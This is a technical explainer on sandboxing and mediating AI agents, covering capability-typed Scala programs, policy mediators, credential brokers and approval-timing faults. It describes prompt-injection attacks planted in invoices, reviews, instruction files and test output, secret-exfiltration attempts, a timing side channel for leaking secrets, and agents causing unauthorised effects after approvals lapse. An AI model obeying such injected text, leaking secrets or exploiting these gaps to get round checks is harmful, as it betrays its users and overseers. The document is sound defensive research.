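Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) on capture checking. An agent using TACIT writes short Scala programs instead of making separate tool calls. TACIT compiles each program and runs it only if it passes every check. If a check fails, the agent receives the compiler's error messages and can try again. A program that passes can affect the outside world only through TACIT's library, which provides capabilities for files, commands and the network.

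To open files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the name of a folder and a block of code. The library creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block, and ends the access when the block finishes. The folder limit is checked at runtime because a program may compute a path as it runs. If the path lies outside the folder, the library does not open it. Because the program itself names the folder in the published interface, something else, such as the library's settings or a sandbox, must stop it from requesting the whole disk.

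The compiler makes sure that the capability stays inside the block. Suppose the block returns a function that will read a file later. The function holds the block's capability, `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of the returned value cannot include it, and the compiler rejects the program. It also rejects a program that stores the function in a variable outside the block. In a subtler case from Scala's documentation, a block writes to a log file while it processes each item in a list. With an ordinary list, all the writing happens inside the block, so the compiler accepts the program. A lazy list computes each item only when some code uses it, which might be after the file has closed, so the compiler rejects that version.

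TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper type called `Classified`. The owner marks certain folders as classified, and programs receive the contents of files there only in wrapped form. A program can apply a function to wrapped text with `map`, which accepts only pure functions and returns a wrapped result. If a program prints a wrapped value, the agent sees `Classified(****)`, while a separate channel shows the real value to the user. Unlike file capabilities, the wrapper persists from one turn of a conversation to the next.

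Suppose the invoice agent wants to check an account number on an invoice against a confidential record of the supplier's bank details. TACIT's rules accept this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/company/suppliers") {
  val record = readClassified("/company/suppliers/acme.txt")
  val found = record.map(text => text.contains("5529"))
  println(found)
}
```

The function inside `map` looks for "5529" in the record and does nothing else, so it is pure. The user sees "true" or "false", but the agent sees only asterisks. This protects the record, but it also means the agent cannot use the answer to decide whether to pay.

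The next program tries to send the record to a website. Here `host` and `page` are ordinary pieces of text that identify the site.

```scala
requestNetwork(Set(host)) {
  requestFileSystem("/company/suppliers") {
    val record = readClassified("/company/suppliers/acme.txt")
    record.map(text => httpPost(page, text))
  }
}
```

`httpPost` needs the network capability, here called `net`, that the outer block supplies. The function inside `map` therefore has the type `String ->{net} String`. `map` requires a function of type `String -> String`, whose capture set is empty, so the compiler rejects the whole program before it can open the file. The program could legally post some other text from the same block, because the error is using `net` in a function that has access to the secret.

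Agents often need a language model to summarise or interpret text because a simple function cannot. TACIT can pass wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, which might run on the user's own computer, and it wraps the reply as well. The main agent can therefore have a confidential contract summarised without reading the contract or the summary. The people who run the second model must ensure that it does not keep the text for use in later conversations, because the types cannot guarantee this.

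Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program bypass these checks. A cast, for example, makes the compiler treat a value as if it had a different type, so a program could use one to turn `String ->{net} String` into `String -> String`. TACIT compiles agents' programs in safe mode, which forbids unchecked casts, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection, which lets a program look up code by name as it runs. These programs can call shared library code only if that code passed the same checks or a programmer marked it as safe. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message and then calls an ordinary, unsafe mailer. The compiler does not verify functions marked as safe, so they become part of the trusted base.

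Safe mode does not track exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because too many ordinary operations can fail, including any division. An error message could still contain a secret, so TACIT catches exceptions at runtime and turns them into values that it can wrap.

### TACIT's test results

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, including login keys and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some of which involved the secrets, and paired each with 10 prompt injections. Some injections were disguised as system messages or included a claim that the secrets were only test data, and others contained ready-made code to read the secret files. They also wrote 11 malicious requests, in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone with a right to them. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted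 all 131 trials with and without the `Classified` wrapper.

With the wrapper, neither model's output contained a secret in any trial. Without it, Claude's output was free of secrets in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax's in 91.6 percent. These averages hide a large difference between the two types of attack:

| Leaks without the wrapper | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with injections (120) | 0 | 3 |
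| Malicious requests (11) | 2 | 8 |

The wrapper therefore made the most difference when the user was the attacker. Claude resisted every injection without it, so those 120 trials are weak evidence of whether the types would have stopped a model that followed the injected instructions. The MiniMax trials are better evidence, because the model leaked secrets in 11 trials without the wrapper and in none with it.

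The wrapper did not stop the agents from completing legitimate tasks. Claude completed 99.2 percent of them with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Claude did worse without the wrapper because it often ran out of time or steps, or stopped to warn the user about an injection. They do not claim that the wrapper made Claude more capable.

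They also adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests in four simulated settings: banking, office work, the chat service Slack and travel. Of 1,926 attacks on two models, one met the benchmark's criterion for success. The attacker had planted an advertisement for a hotel in another hotel's reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel, but the attack counted as a success because the agent quoted the reviews to the user.

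In this version, the agent received most of the text an attacker could have written, such as emails and reviews, only in wrapped form. The wrapper kept hostile instructions away from the agent as well as keeping secrets in. The purity rule may not have covered every tool. The published description of the function that sends money lists no capability, and the agents' instructions included a warning that side effects inside `map` would happen immediately. The low attack rate may therefore be due more to hiding the text than to restricting the tools.

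Odersky and colleagues describe the share of user tasks completed as comparable to that of CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data while a program runs. In two settings, TACIT was far behind with the model o4-mini-high:

| Tasks completed | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
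| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

They took CaMeL's figures from its own paper instead of running it again, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

Two further experiments tested whether writing typed programs makes agents less useful when nobody is attacking them. On τ²-bench's airline and retail customer-service conversations, all three models tested scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to more clearly structured tool results and to the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five faults.

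In the customer-service tests, most of the agents' programs compiled, even though Scala's capture checking is too new to appear often in models' training data. The compiler rejected between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of programs, depending on the model and setting, and the agents usually corrected these in one or two attempts. Many of the errors were unrelated to capabilities, such as forgetting that a dollar sign has a special meaning in some Scala strings.

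### What the types do not cover

TACIT's guarantee ends when a program starts an external command. If the agent may run a tool written in another language, the compiler can check only that the agent has permission to start it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding a sandbox. Limits like Nono's would work here because they also apply to every process the agent starts.

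A pure function can also leak information through the time it takes. It might finish at once if the first digit of a secret is even and run for ten seconds if it is odd. The agent never sees the digit, but it can notice the delay. One call reveals a single bit, and an agent that could make similar calls for other digits could learn more.

Type checking does not show whether a permitted action is correct. A program that pays the wrong supplier, or pays the right one twice, can satisfy every capability rule.

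All of this depends on the compiler applying the rules correctly. Odersky and colleagues cite computer-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but not yet for safe mode as a whole. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental", and VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* reports that safe mode is available only in the compiler's nightly test versions.

### Different permissions for each phase of a task

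In LACUNA, by Zhao and colleagues, a developer writes the outline of a program and leaves gaps for a model to fill. Each gap is a call to a function named `agent`, with a task in plain English and the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it there.

The model's code can therefore use only the variables and tools available at the gap. With capture checking switched on, this also determines its capabilities, and a developer can give each phase of a task different ones. An outline for the invoice agent might look like this:

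```scala
val bills: List[Bill] =
  withInvoices { folder => agent("list this week's bills") }
val receipts: List[Receipt] =
  withBank { bank => agent("pay these bills") }
```

The developer would write `withInvoices` and `withBank` so that each supplies a capability for one block only. While the model reads the invoices, it has no access to the bank. If a malicious invoice causes the model to write code that makes a payment, the compiler rejects the code because the bank capability does not exist at that point. In the payment phase, the model can use the bank but can no longer open the invoice folder. The list of bills still passes from one phase to the next, and the compiler would not catch a false account number in it because the number would have the correct type.

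LACUNA also lets a trusted local model adapt code to secret text. In TACIT, the agent must write the function for `map` without having seen the text. LACUNA lets that function contain another gap, which the local model fills once the text is available. The compiler still requires the new code to be pure, so that code cannot send the text anywhere.

Their tests suggest that this style of programming is harder for models than ordinary tool calls. On 392 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls, a 14-point difference, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4 percent of DeepSeek's programs for retail tasks. It rejected 3.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's programs in retail and 89 percent in telecommunications, where Gemini made little progress. TACIT reported small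 gains on the same benchmark, but it tested different models, and its agents kept an ordinary conversation loop. The effect of typed programs on performance therefore probably depends on both the model and how much of the agent's control flow the model has to write.

On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons but let through more attacks. It let through 7 of 949 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types keep an agent within the permissions the developer granted, but those permissions may be broader than necessary, and the types do not prevent the agent from misusing a permission the task requires.

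## How does a mediator judge a single operation?

Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill for 4,200 euros from a supplier on the company's approved list. The model emits a call to the pay operation with an account number, an amount and a reference. The harness holds the call back and passes it to the mediator, which works through seven steps:

1. Identify the operation and the agent that requested it.
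2. Put the arguments into a standard form.
3. Find a grant that covers the operation with these arguments.
4. Apply any further rules about the arguments and about earlier operations.
5. Decide.
6. Perform the operation, if the decision allows it.
7. Record the decision and the outcome.

### Identifying the operation

Different tools can cause the same effect. The invoice agent could pay through the bank tool or, if it had one, a general tool for web requests. A policy that lists tools by name would need rules for both. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates every call into four items: a type of operation from a fixed list, the target, the expected change in the outside world, and the document or other source that most directly led the agent to propose the call. The policy applies to these items, whatever the tool's name.

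In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, the developer declares each tool's effects in advance. The declaration for a mail tool might specify one message for each address in the recipient argument, so a call with two recipients counts as two effects. The mediator relies on these declarations. In one test, a tool deleted more than its declaration listed, and the mediator let the undeclared deletion through.

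An agent can also write the same request in different ways. *Faramesh* (2026) argues that equivalent requests must get the same decision, so it bases every decision and log entry on one standard form rather than the agent's raw output. For example, the path `invoices/../payroll/may.csv` starts in the invoice folder but leads to the payroll, because `..` means "go up one folder". A mediator has to resolve such steps, and any links to other folders, before it compares the path with a permission.

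Amounts can also be ambiguous. "4.200" means four thousand two hundred in Germany and four point two in Britain. If the mediator reads it as 4.2 and the bank reads it as 4,200, the mediator could approve a payment that exceeds the daily limit. The mediator should therefore send the bank the number it checked, not the agent's original text.

### Finding a grant

CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, gives this step an exact form. A capability in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect and *φ* is a test on the arguments. Let *eff*(*t*) be the type of effect that tool *t* causes. The capability covers a call to *t* with arguments *a* if

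*eff*(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(*a*) is true.

The mediator allows a call only if the calling agent holds a capability that covers it. CapScope has three types of effect: reading files, writing files and running commands. For files, *φ* tests whether the path, in standard form, lies inside a given folder. For commands, the mediator splits the text into separate commands and tests each against a list of allowed prefixes, so permission to run the test program `pytest` does not extend to a second command on the same line. An invoice agent would need a fourth type, payment, with a test that accepts only payees on the approved list.

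The same definition gives attenuation an exact meaning. A capability (*e*, *φ*′) is no broader than (*e*, *φ*) if *φ* accepts every argument that *φ*′ accepts. If tests were arbitrary programs, no procedure could check this for every pair. CapScope instead stores each test as plain data, either a folder or a list of commands, so the harness can compare two tests directly.

In the attack with the forged signing key, CapScope's main agent delegates the work to two other agents, a runner that executes the tests and a patcher that edits the source code. The runner reads the attacker's note in the test output, but its attempt to change the key fails because it has no capability for writing files. A single policy for all the agents could not block this attempt, because it would have to give every agent the patcher's permission to edit source code.

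In Agenra, every effect must fit both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling for the application. Each permission has a quota, which is one use unless the developer sets another number. Because permissions can run out, it matters which one the mediator counts an effect against. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a policy with two single-use permissions, the first for deleting object B and the second for deleting object A. The mediator counts each deletion against the first permission that matches, so an agent can delete A and then B.

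A developer widens the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up this permission and leaves none for B, so the old sequence fails, but the agent can delete A twice, which the old policy did not allow. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for changes like this and tested it on 51 of their own. It certified all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe, since raising a quota from one message to two keeps every old task working but permits a second message.

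### Rules about data and earlier operations

Suppose an agent has to send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. A grant for sending mail to Alice does not determine what the mail may contain. Agenra adds several rules for this task:

- The text must have the label "public". When an operation combines several values, the result takes the strictest label among them, so adding a public paragraph to the confidential report leaves it confidential.
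- The text must come from a particular function that removes the confidential parts. The same words from any other source do not qualify.
- The address must match the one returned by a lookup in the company's directory. If a second lookup returns a different address, the agent can no longer send the report at all during that task.

To apply these rules, the mediator must identify the values a call actually uses. The agent therefore refers to stored results by identifier, and the mediator retrieves the values itself. This prevents the agent from submitting the confidential report labeled as the public summary.

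The rules still depend on the developer's judgement. If the function leaves a secret in the text, the label is wrong and the mediator sends the secret. The rules also let an agent run an attacker's text through the function and send the output to Alice, unless the developer adds a rule that the function's input must be the report.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) handles history more generally. Its mediator keeps facts about the session and evaluates a policy in Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts. In one example, it blocks an email to an outside address because of the labels on the email's contents.

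### Deciding, performing and recording

Agenra's mediator can allow a call, deny it, or pause it until some requirement, such as a review, is met. A rule that forbids the call takes precedence over a pause, so nobody has to review a request that would fail anyway.

Most of these systems decide by fixed rules. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether each operation is necessary for the task and safe. It intercepts system calls, so it can block one harmful action inside a tool while the rest of the tool's work continues. CapScope cannot do this because it checks only the command that starts the tool. A model can also judge cases that no rule anticipated. But its decisions are probabilistic, whereas mediators were attractive mainly because their decisions did not depend on a model's judgement.

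Once Agenra allows a call, it counts the call against the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the quota if the tool fails. Suppose the connection to the bank breaks after the agent requests a payment of 4,200 euros. The bank may or may not have paid. If the mediator restored the quota, the agent could pay the same bill twice within the daily limit. Leaving the quota reduced is safer, but if the bank never paid, the agent can't use that 4,200 euros of the day's limit.

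### How well CapScope worked

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one fault for the agents to repair. They planted an instruction to run a program or write a file that the repair did not require. The instruction was in one of five places: the project's description, an instruction file that agents load automatically, a file describing a skill, a comment in the code, or the output of the tests. They ran every combination of project and place three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

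| Arrangement | Attack succeeded (of 75) | Repair succeeded (of 75) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the planted actions were ordinary ones that the list did not mention. The best comparison for CapScope is the shared policy for each task, which the harness also drew up before any agent read the planted text. Agents completed 68 repairs under each arrangement, but the shared policy let through 33 attacks and CapScope let through 3. The model was no more cautious under CapScope. It proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the mediator stopped most of these attempts.

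All three successful attacks came through the instruction file that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways for an attack to succeed. A permission may be broader than the subtask needs, or the planted text may lead the main agent, when it delegates, to give another agent the permission the attacker wants. The mediator cannot correct either error, because the call is within the permissions it has on record.

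CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial permissions omitted a file the agents had to change. In two more, the runner proposed the right edit, but the job never reached an agent that could make it. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time. The longer running times seem to come largely from the model, which often repeated refused requests. The evaluation used small projects and a single model, so the size of the benefit could differ elsewhere.

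### Keeping credentials with the mediator

A mediator cannot limit payments if the agent can log in to the bank without going through it. An agent that has read a password can also leak that password. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) therefore keeps the credentials in a separate program, the broker, which acts as the mediator. The broker carries out the action itself, whereas in Nono the tool sends a request and a proxy adds the credential.

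The agent first opens a session with the broker and asks for a capability for a particular purpose. The broker grants it, refuses it or asks for further approval. If it grants the capability, the agent receives an identifier that works only in that session. To use it, the agent sends the identifier with the details of the action. The broker checks that:

- the session and the capability exist;
- the message is not a copy of an earlier one, using a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp;
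- nobody has revoked the capability, and it has not expired or reached its quota;
- the policy allows the action;
- the details fit the limits for this type of action.

Only then does it use the credential. Afterwards it adds an entry to a log in which later alterations are detectable.

For web requests, the limits cover the method, host, path and message structure. A capability for the bank could allow one-off payments but exclude the field that makes a payment repeat every month. For SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote computers, the broker runs an approved command itself and checks the remote computer's identity against a stored key. Jin and colleagues decided against having the broker sign login requests for the agent because they considered misuse of such a service too hard to limit.

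CapSeal was compared with two arrangements that gave the agent direct access to the credentials. When a prompt asked the agent to reveal a web access key, the key leaked in every trial with direct access and in none with CapSeal. In the other tests, no SSH key leaked under any arrangement and no agent used a credential for an unauthorised purpose, so they give no evidence that CapSeal prevents such misuse better than the alternatives. All legitimate requests succeeded. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

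### The gap between checking and acting

A mediator's correct decision can become wrong before the tool acts. For example, the mediator might reuse a decision it made in the morning about a supplier that the company removed at noon. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found the same cause behind several problems that researchers had studied separately: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". These problems include permissions that outlive their task, files that change after the agent reads them, and tools whose behaviour changes after their first approval. To save time, *AgentBouncer* reuses its model's decisions for the rest of a run and can extend permission for one file to everything in the surrounding folder, which exposes it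 to this risk.

An approval can also be too vague from the start. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security notices about since-repaired faults in three agent products. In five, something changed between the approval and the action. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover. Thirteen of the notices concern one product, so the numbers do not indicate how common these faults are in general.

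Agents do not reliably notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks on simulated services and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of the conditions changed partway through without notice to the agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused an unauthorised effect in 30 of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. Prompt notices reduced these figures to zero and one. Notices helped two smaller models less, and no notice can help if the change comes after the agent has sent its request.

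One remedy is to check again just before acting. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an early study of these faults in agents, proposes combining the check and the action in one tool, so that the model has no turn between them. According to Rashidi, this and two other measures together reduced the share of runs with such a fault from 12 to 8 percent. A second check shortens the gap but may not close it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, rechecking caught every approval that had already lapsed but missed every one that lapsed between the recheck and the write.

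To close the gap, the decision must specify the exact effect, including the operation, the target and the full contents, so that it cannot apply to anything else. The final check and the effect must also be atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between them. A database can do this by holding a lock while it checks the approval and writes the change. The mediator also needs its own copy of the arguments, because the agent's program might alter the originals after the check.

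The invoice agent's daily limit needs a lock too. Suppose two copies of the agent each request a 6,000-euro payment at the same moment. If the mediator checks both requests before recording either, both pass, and the company pays 12,000 euros. If the mediator holds a lock while it checks each request and adds the amount to the day's total, it refuses the second request.

A lock in one service cannot stop another service from changing its own records, so Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a permission that works once, for one exact effect, and soon expires. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. If the bookkeeper withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but causes more legitimate requests to fail.

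The facts behind a decision must also belong together. Suppose the bookkeeper approves an invoice for 4,200 euros, and the supplier then corrects it to 4,600. She approves the new version and later withdraws that approval, but forgets to withdraw the first. A mediator that separately looks for an active approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although no active approval covers 4,600 euros. Santos-Grueiro's checker, CommitGate, avoids this by requiring a single approval to meet every condition. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds, compared with simpler code that enforced the same policy.

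Exact approvals can also lead to refused requests when many agents change the same record. In one test, 16 requests arrived together, each with permission to change the current version. The first to succeed created a new version, so the service refused the other 15.

### Proposing and committing

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) combines these ideas in a protocol for device drivers written by a language model. A driver turns requests from the operating system's kernel into commands for a device such as a disk. Hu and colleagues assume that the model may be malicious and that its mistakes may be impossible to undo. They doubt that proofs about the code would be enough in this setting, so they let the driver plan commands but not send them. This is a position paper, and they have not built the system, formally proved its guarantee or measured its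 speed.

The mediator has a specification of what each request should produce. For a request to write to the disk, the specification fixes the type of command, the starting block (disks store data in numbered blocks), the length and the area of memory that holds the data. The driver may choose only which free slot in the device's queue to use. The specification also lists every possible outcome: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, or a partial write.

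The protocol works as follows:

1. **Observe.** The mediator keeps the kernel's request and passes the job to the driver. The driver asks for the information it needs, such as which slots are free. With the answer, it receives a sealed token, which it cannot forge. The token identifies the request and the version of the information, and it has an expiry time. If the driver observes again, the old token becomes invalid.
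2. **Propose.** The driver submits one command, together with its token.
3. **Validate.** The mediator takes a lock and checks the token. It rejects a token that the driver has used before, that has expired, or that refers to outdated information. It then compares each fixed field with the kernel's original request and checks that the chosen slot is free. The token is now spent, even if the mediator rejects the command.
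4. **Commit.** Still holding the lock, the mediator sends the command to the device using its own trusted code.
5. **Read the actual outcome.** The mediator gets the result from the device, not from the driver. It finds the result in the specification's list, updates its records and reports to the kernel.

If validation fails, nothing reaches the device. The driver can observe again and make a new proposal. Because the token is single-use, repeating a request cannot produce a second effect, at least if the system does not crash.

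Hu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that asks a driver to write eight blocks of data from memory area B to blocks 100 to 107. The driver proposes a command with the right length and memory area but a starting block of 200. That command would overwrite other data, and generating a better driver later would not recover it.

Two common safeguards would let this command through. An IOMMU, a hardware guard that limits which parts of memory a device can use, would allow it because the command reads from area B, as it should, and the IOMMU has no information about block numbers. A general device-safety monitor, which checks that commands are legal for the device, would allow it because block 200 exists and the driver may write to it. Unlike the monitor, the mediator has a record of what the kernel requested, so it compares 200 with 100 and rejects the command.

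The same method would help with the approved supplier who adds a few hundred euros to a bill. The payment satisfies rules about payees and daily totals, just as block 200 satisfies the rules of the disk. If the mediator had the company's purchase order, it could require the payment to match the amount in the order.

The mediator is meant to guarantee that the effects, in the order they occur, always form the beginning of a sequence that the specification allows. A driver can still do nothing, or always make the worst permitted choice. If the specification is wrong, the mediator will enforce the mistake. The lock covers only one command at a time, so a task whose commands must all succeed or all fail together needs another mechanism.

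### Six conditions for checking an effect

The comparison between block 100 and block 200 is simple because a device command shows clearly what it is for. Hu and colleagues set out six conditions that an effect must meet for this kind of checking to work. They contrast commands to a device, checked against a driver's specification, with raw block writes, checked against the specification of a file system, which organises a disk into files and folders. Three of the conditions depend on the information that the effects themselves contain:

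| Condition | Device command | Raw block write |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility: one effect shows which operation it belongs to | The command itself is marked as a read or a write | The same write could be part of creating, deleting or renaming a folder |
| Observable inputs: the mediator has everything the specification depends on | It has the kernel's request and the permitted memory area | It lacks the user's identity, which determines whether that user may create the folder |
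| Correlatability: the mediator can group effects by operation and put them in order | One command is one operation, and the lock fixes the order | Writes from several operations arrive mixed together, without labels |

To reconstruct the missing information from block writes alone, a mediator would need its own version of much of the file system, including the code that reads folders, manages simultaneous operations and recovers from crashes. That would make it about as complicated as the program it was checking. Hu and colleagues conclude that a mediator should work at the level the specification describes. If the rules concern files and folders, it should check requests to create or delete them, not the resulting block writes.

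For agents, this favours checking a call to pay a supplier over checking the network traffic it produces. It also suggests why *AgentBouncer* gives its model the task and the tool call along with each system call, since a system call alone often does not show what the agent is trying to do.

The other three conditions depend on how engineers build the system around the effects:

- **Completeness.** This is complete mediation under another name. A driver that shared memory with the kernel could change the kernel's data without proposing anything, so the mediator has to control access to memory as well.
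- **Enumerable outcomes.** The mediator must have a full list of the results an operation can return. It does not need to know why a disk reports an error, but if the disk returns something outside the list, the mediator cannot tell what state the disk is in. Hu and colleagues say the system should then stop.
- **Explicit durability.** A successful write means that data has reached the device, but the data may still be in temporary memory and disappear in a power cut. The driver must therefore propose a separate command to save it permanently, which the mediator can check and the device can confirm. If permanence depended only on the order of the writes, the mediator would have to work out which data had survived.

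Checking can still use a lot of resources even when all six conditions are met. For a driver, the mediator has to track little more than pending requests, free slots and permitted memory areas. For a file system, even at the level of files and folders, it would need a record of every name and a digital fingerprint of every file's contents. Hu and colleagues leave open how much delay the lock would add and how often a driver's proposal would be out of date by the time the mediator checked it.

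## Why use both, and how do they fit together?

Researchers disagree about whether to check a program's effects before it runs or when it requests them. Odersky and colleagues, who built TACIT's type checks, argue for checking early because the compiler catches errors before the program runs, the checks add no runtime overhead, and the result holds for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

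Hu and colleagues, who designed the propose-and-commit protocol for device drivers, would decide whether to allow an effect when the program is about to cause it. They argue that a proof is about a description of the program, while what reaches the device depends on the actual run. If the proof rests on a false assumption, the program causes the harmful effect and nobody gets a warning.

### When a proof is enough

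Hu and colleagues name four conditions that a proof needs:

1. Every new version of the program comes with a proof that someone can check.
2. The proof's model of the hardware and surrounding software is complete and correct.
3. The tools that turn the proved code into an executable program are trustworthy.
4. The machine runs exactly the code that the proof covers.

Hu and colleagues consider these conditions unmet for native drivers that a possibly malicious model rewrites for each machine. TACIT comes closer to meeting them. The model need not supply a proof, because the compiler infers the types and rejects any program that breaks the rules. The harness compiles each program and runs the result itself, so the fourth condition holds as long as nobody tampers with the harness. Hu and colleagues also object that every rewritten driver needs a new proof, but TACIT's compiler checks a typical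 program in less than a second.

The second condition is harder to meet, because the compiler relies on what the trusted library declares about each function. Suppose a programmer adds a pay function for the invoice agent, marks it as safe, and forgets to declare that it uses the bank capability. The compiler will treat the function as pure and accept a program that puts a confidential record into a payment's reference field.

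The three advantages of types also have limits. Types avoid runtime overhead only for rules that type checking can settle before the program runs. TACIT still checks paths, commands and network hosts against their limits at runtime. The time saved is also small for agents. The credential broker of Jin and colleagues added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request, far less than the time a model takes to write its next request.

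Type checking covers all inputs, which is a clear advantage over testing but a smaller one over a mediator, since a mediator checks every operation the program actually requests. Types have a stronger advantage for secrecy, because a mediator cannot determine exactly from a single run whether the program keeps data secret.

Hu and colleagues' mediator also depends on assumptions: a correct specification, complete mediation and trusted code for carrying out each effect. If the specification wrongly permits a harmful effect, the mediator allows it without warning, as a faulty proof would. They do not claim that their trusted base is smaller than a verifier's, and they concede that a system proved correct down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator. Where such a proof isn't feasible, they still expect verification to help, because a verified driver would make fewer proposals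 that the mediator has to refuse.

The system can reliably decide whether to allow an effect before the code runs if the harness compiles the code itself, every effect goes through an accurately typed interface, and the rule depends only on the code. It has to decide when the code attempts the effect if the compiler can't check the code or the rule depends on values that appear only during the run. Most agents need both kinds of rules.

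### ETAS and the approval that must come first

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming language for agents. Its compiler tries to prove each rule and keeps a runtime check where the proof fails. The main example is a program that reviews changes to a code repository. One agent proposes a patch (a set of edits), and the program asks a person to approve it and applies it if they do.

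The compiler gives each function an escaping-effect row, a list of the operations that may leave the function and reach its caller. The row for the function that handles approval has two operations, asking for approval and applying the patch. This row is a capability bound, but it doesn't record order, so a function that applied the patch before asking for approval would have the same row.

To check the order, the compiler also builds a request summary, which describes every sequence of requests the function might make. It joins the summaries of successive steps end to end, and where the program branches it includes the sequences from both branches. Let *g* be a request for approval and *w* a request to write the patch. The function's summary is

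*A* = *g* ; (1 ⊔ *w*)

where 1 means "no request", the semicolon means "followed by" and ⊔ means "or". The function therefore produces either *g* alone, if the person says no, or *gw*. The rule that approval must precede any write permits the sequences

*P* = 1 ⊔ *g* ; (*g* ⊔ *w*)*

where the star means "any number of times, including none". A permitted sequence is either empty or begins with *g*. The function satisfies the rule if every beginning of every sequence in *A* belongs to *P*. The beginnings are the empty sequence, *g* and *gw*, and all three belong, so the compiler has proved the rule.

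The compiler carries out this test by turning *P* into a security automaton, like the one for the invoice agent's payment total. *P*'s automaton has three states: nobody has asked for approval, somebody has asked, and the program has broken the rule. The compiler computes which states the automaton could be in after each sequence in the summary.

| Sequences the function might produce | Possible final states | Compiler's decision |
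|---|---|---|
| *g* or *gw* | Asked | Accept the function; no runtime check of the order is necessary |
| *wg* | Broken | Reject the function |
| *gw* on one branch, *wg* on another | Asked or broken | Accept the function and keep the automaton as a residual monitor |

In the last case, the automaton runs alongside the program. It lets the run continue if the program asks before writing, and otherwise stops the run before the write.

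This rule requires only that the program ask before it writes. It permits *gwww*, in which one question precedes three writes, and would also permit a program that ignored the answer. In the example, an ordinary "if" statement tests the answer. ETAS also has the host, the trusted software that carries out real operations, check each write using its arguments and the history, even when the order has been proved correct. The host can test whether the person consented to this particular patch and whether the program may write to this path.

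### Why a dry run still counts

Programmers often want to preview a patch without changing any files. In ETAS, they do this with a handler, which is local code that answers a request in place of the outside system. The dry-run handler answers the request to apply the patch by doing nothing and letting the program continue. Since no write leaves the program, the compiler removes the write from the escaping-effect row.

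In ordinary languages with handlers, the request would then disappear from the function's interface. ETAS keeps it in the request summary, so the approval rule also applies to the preview.

Suppose a programmer changes the code to apply the patch before asking for approval, and tries it only in dry runs. If handled requests did not count, the compiler would accept the code, and the first unapproved write would happen when someone ran it without the handler. Because handled requests do count, the compiler rejects the new order at once. The compiler also rejects a write added inside a dry run to the reviewing agent, which may only read. The agent's row does not change, but the compiler finds the forbidden request in the summary.

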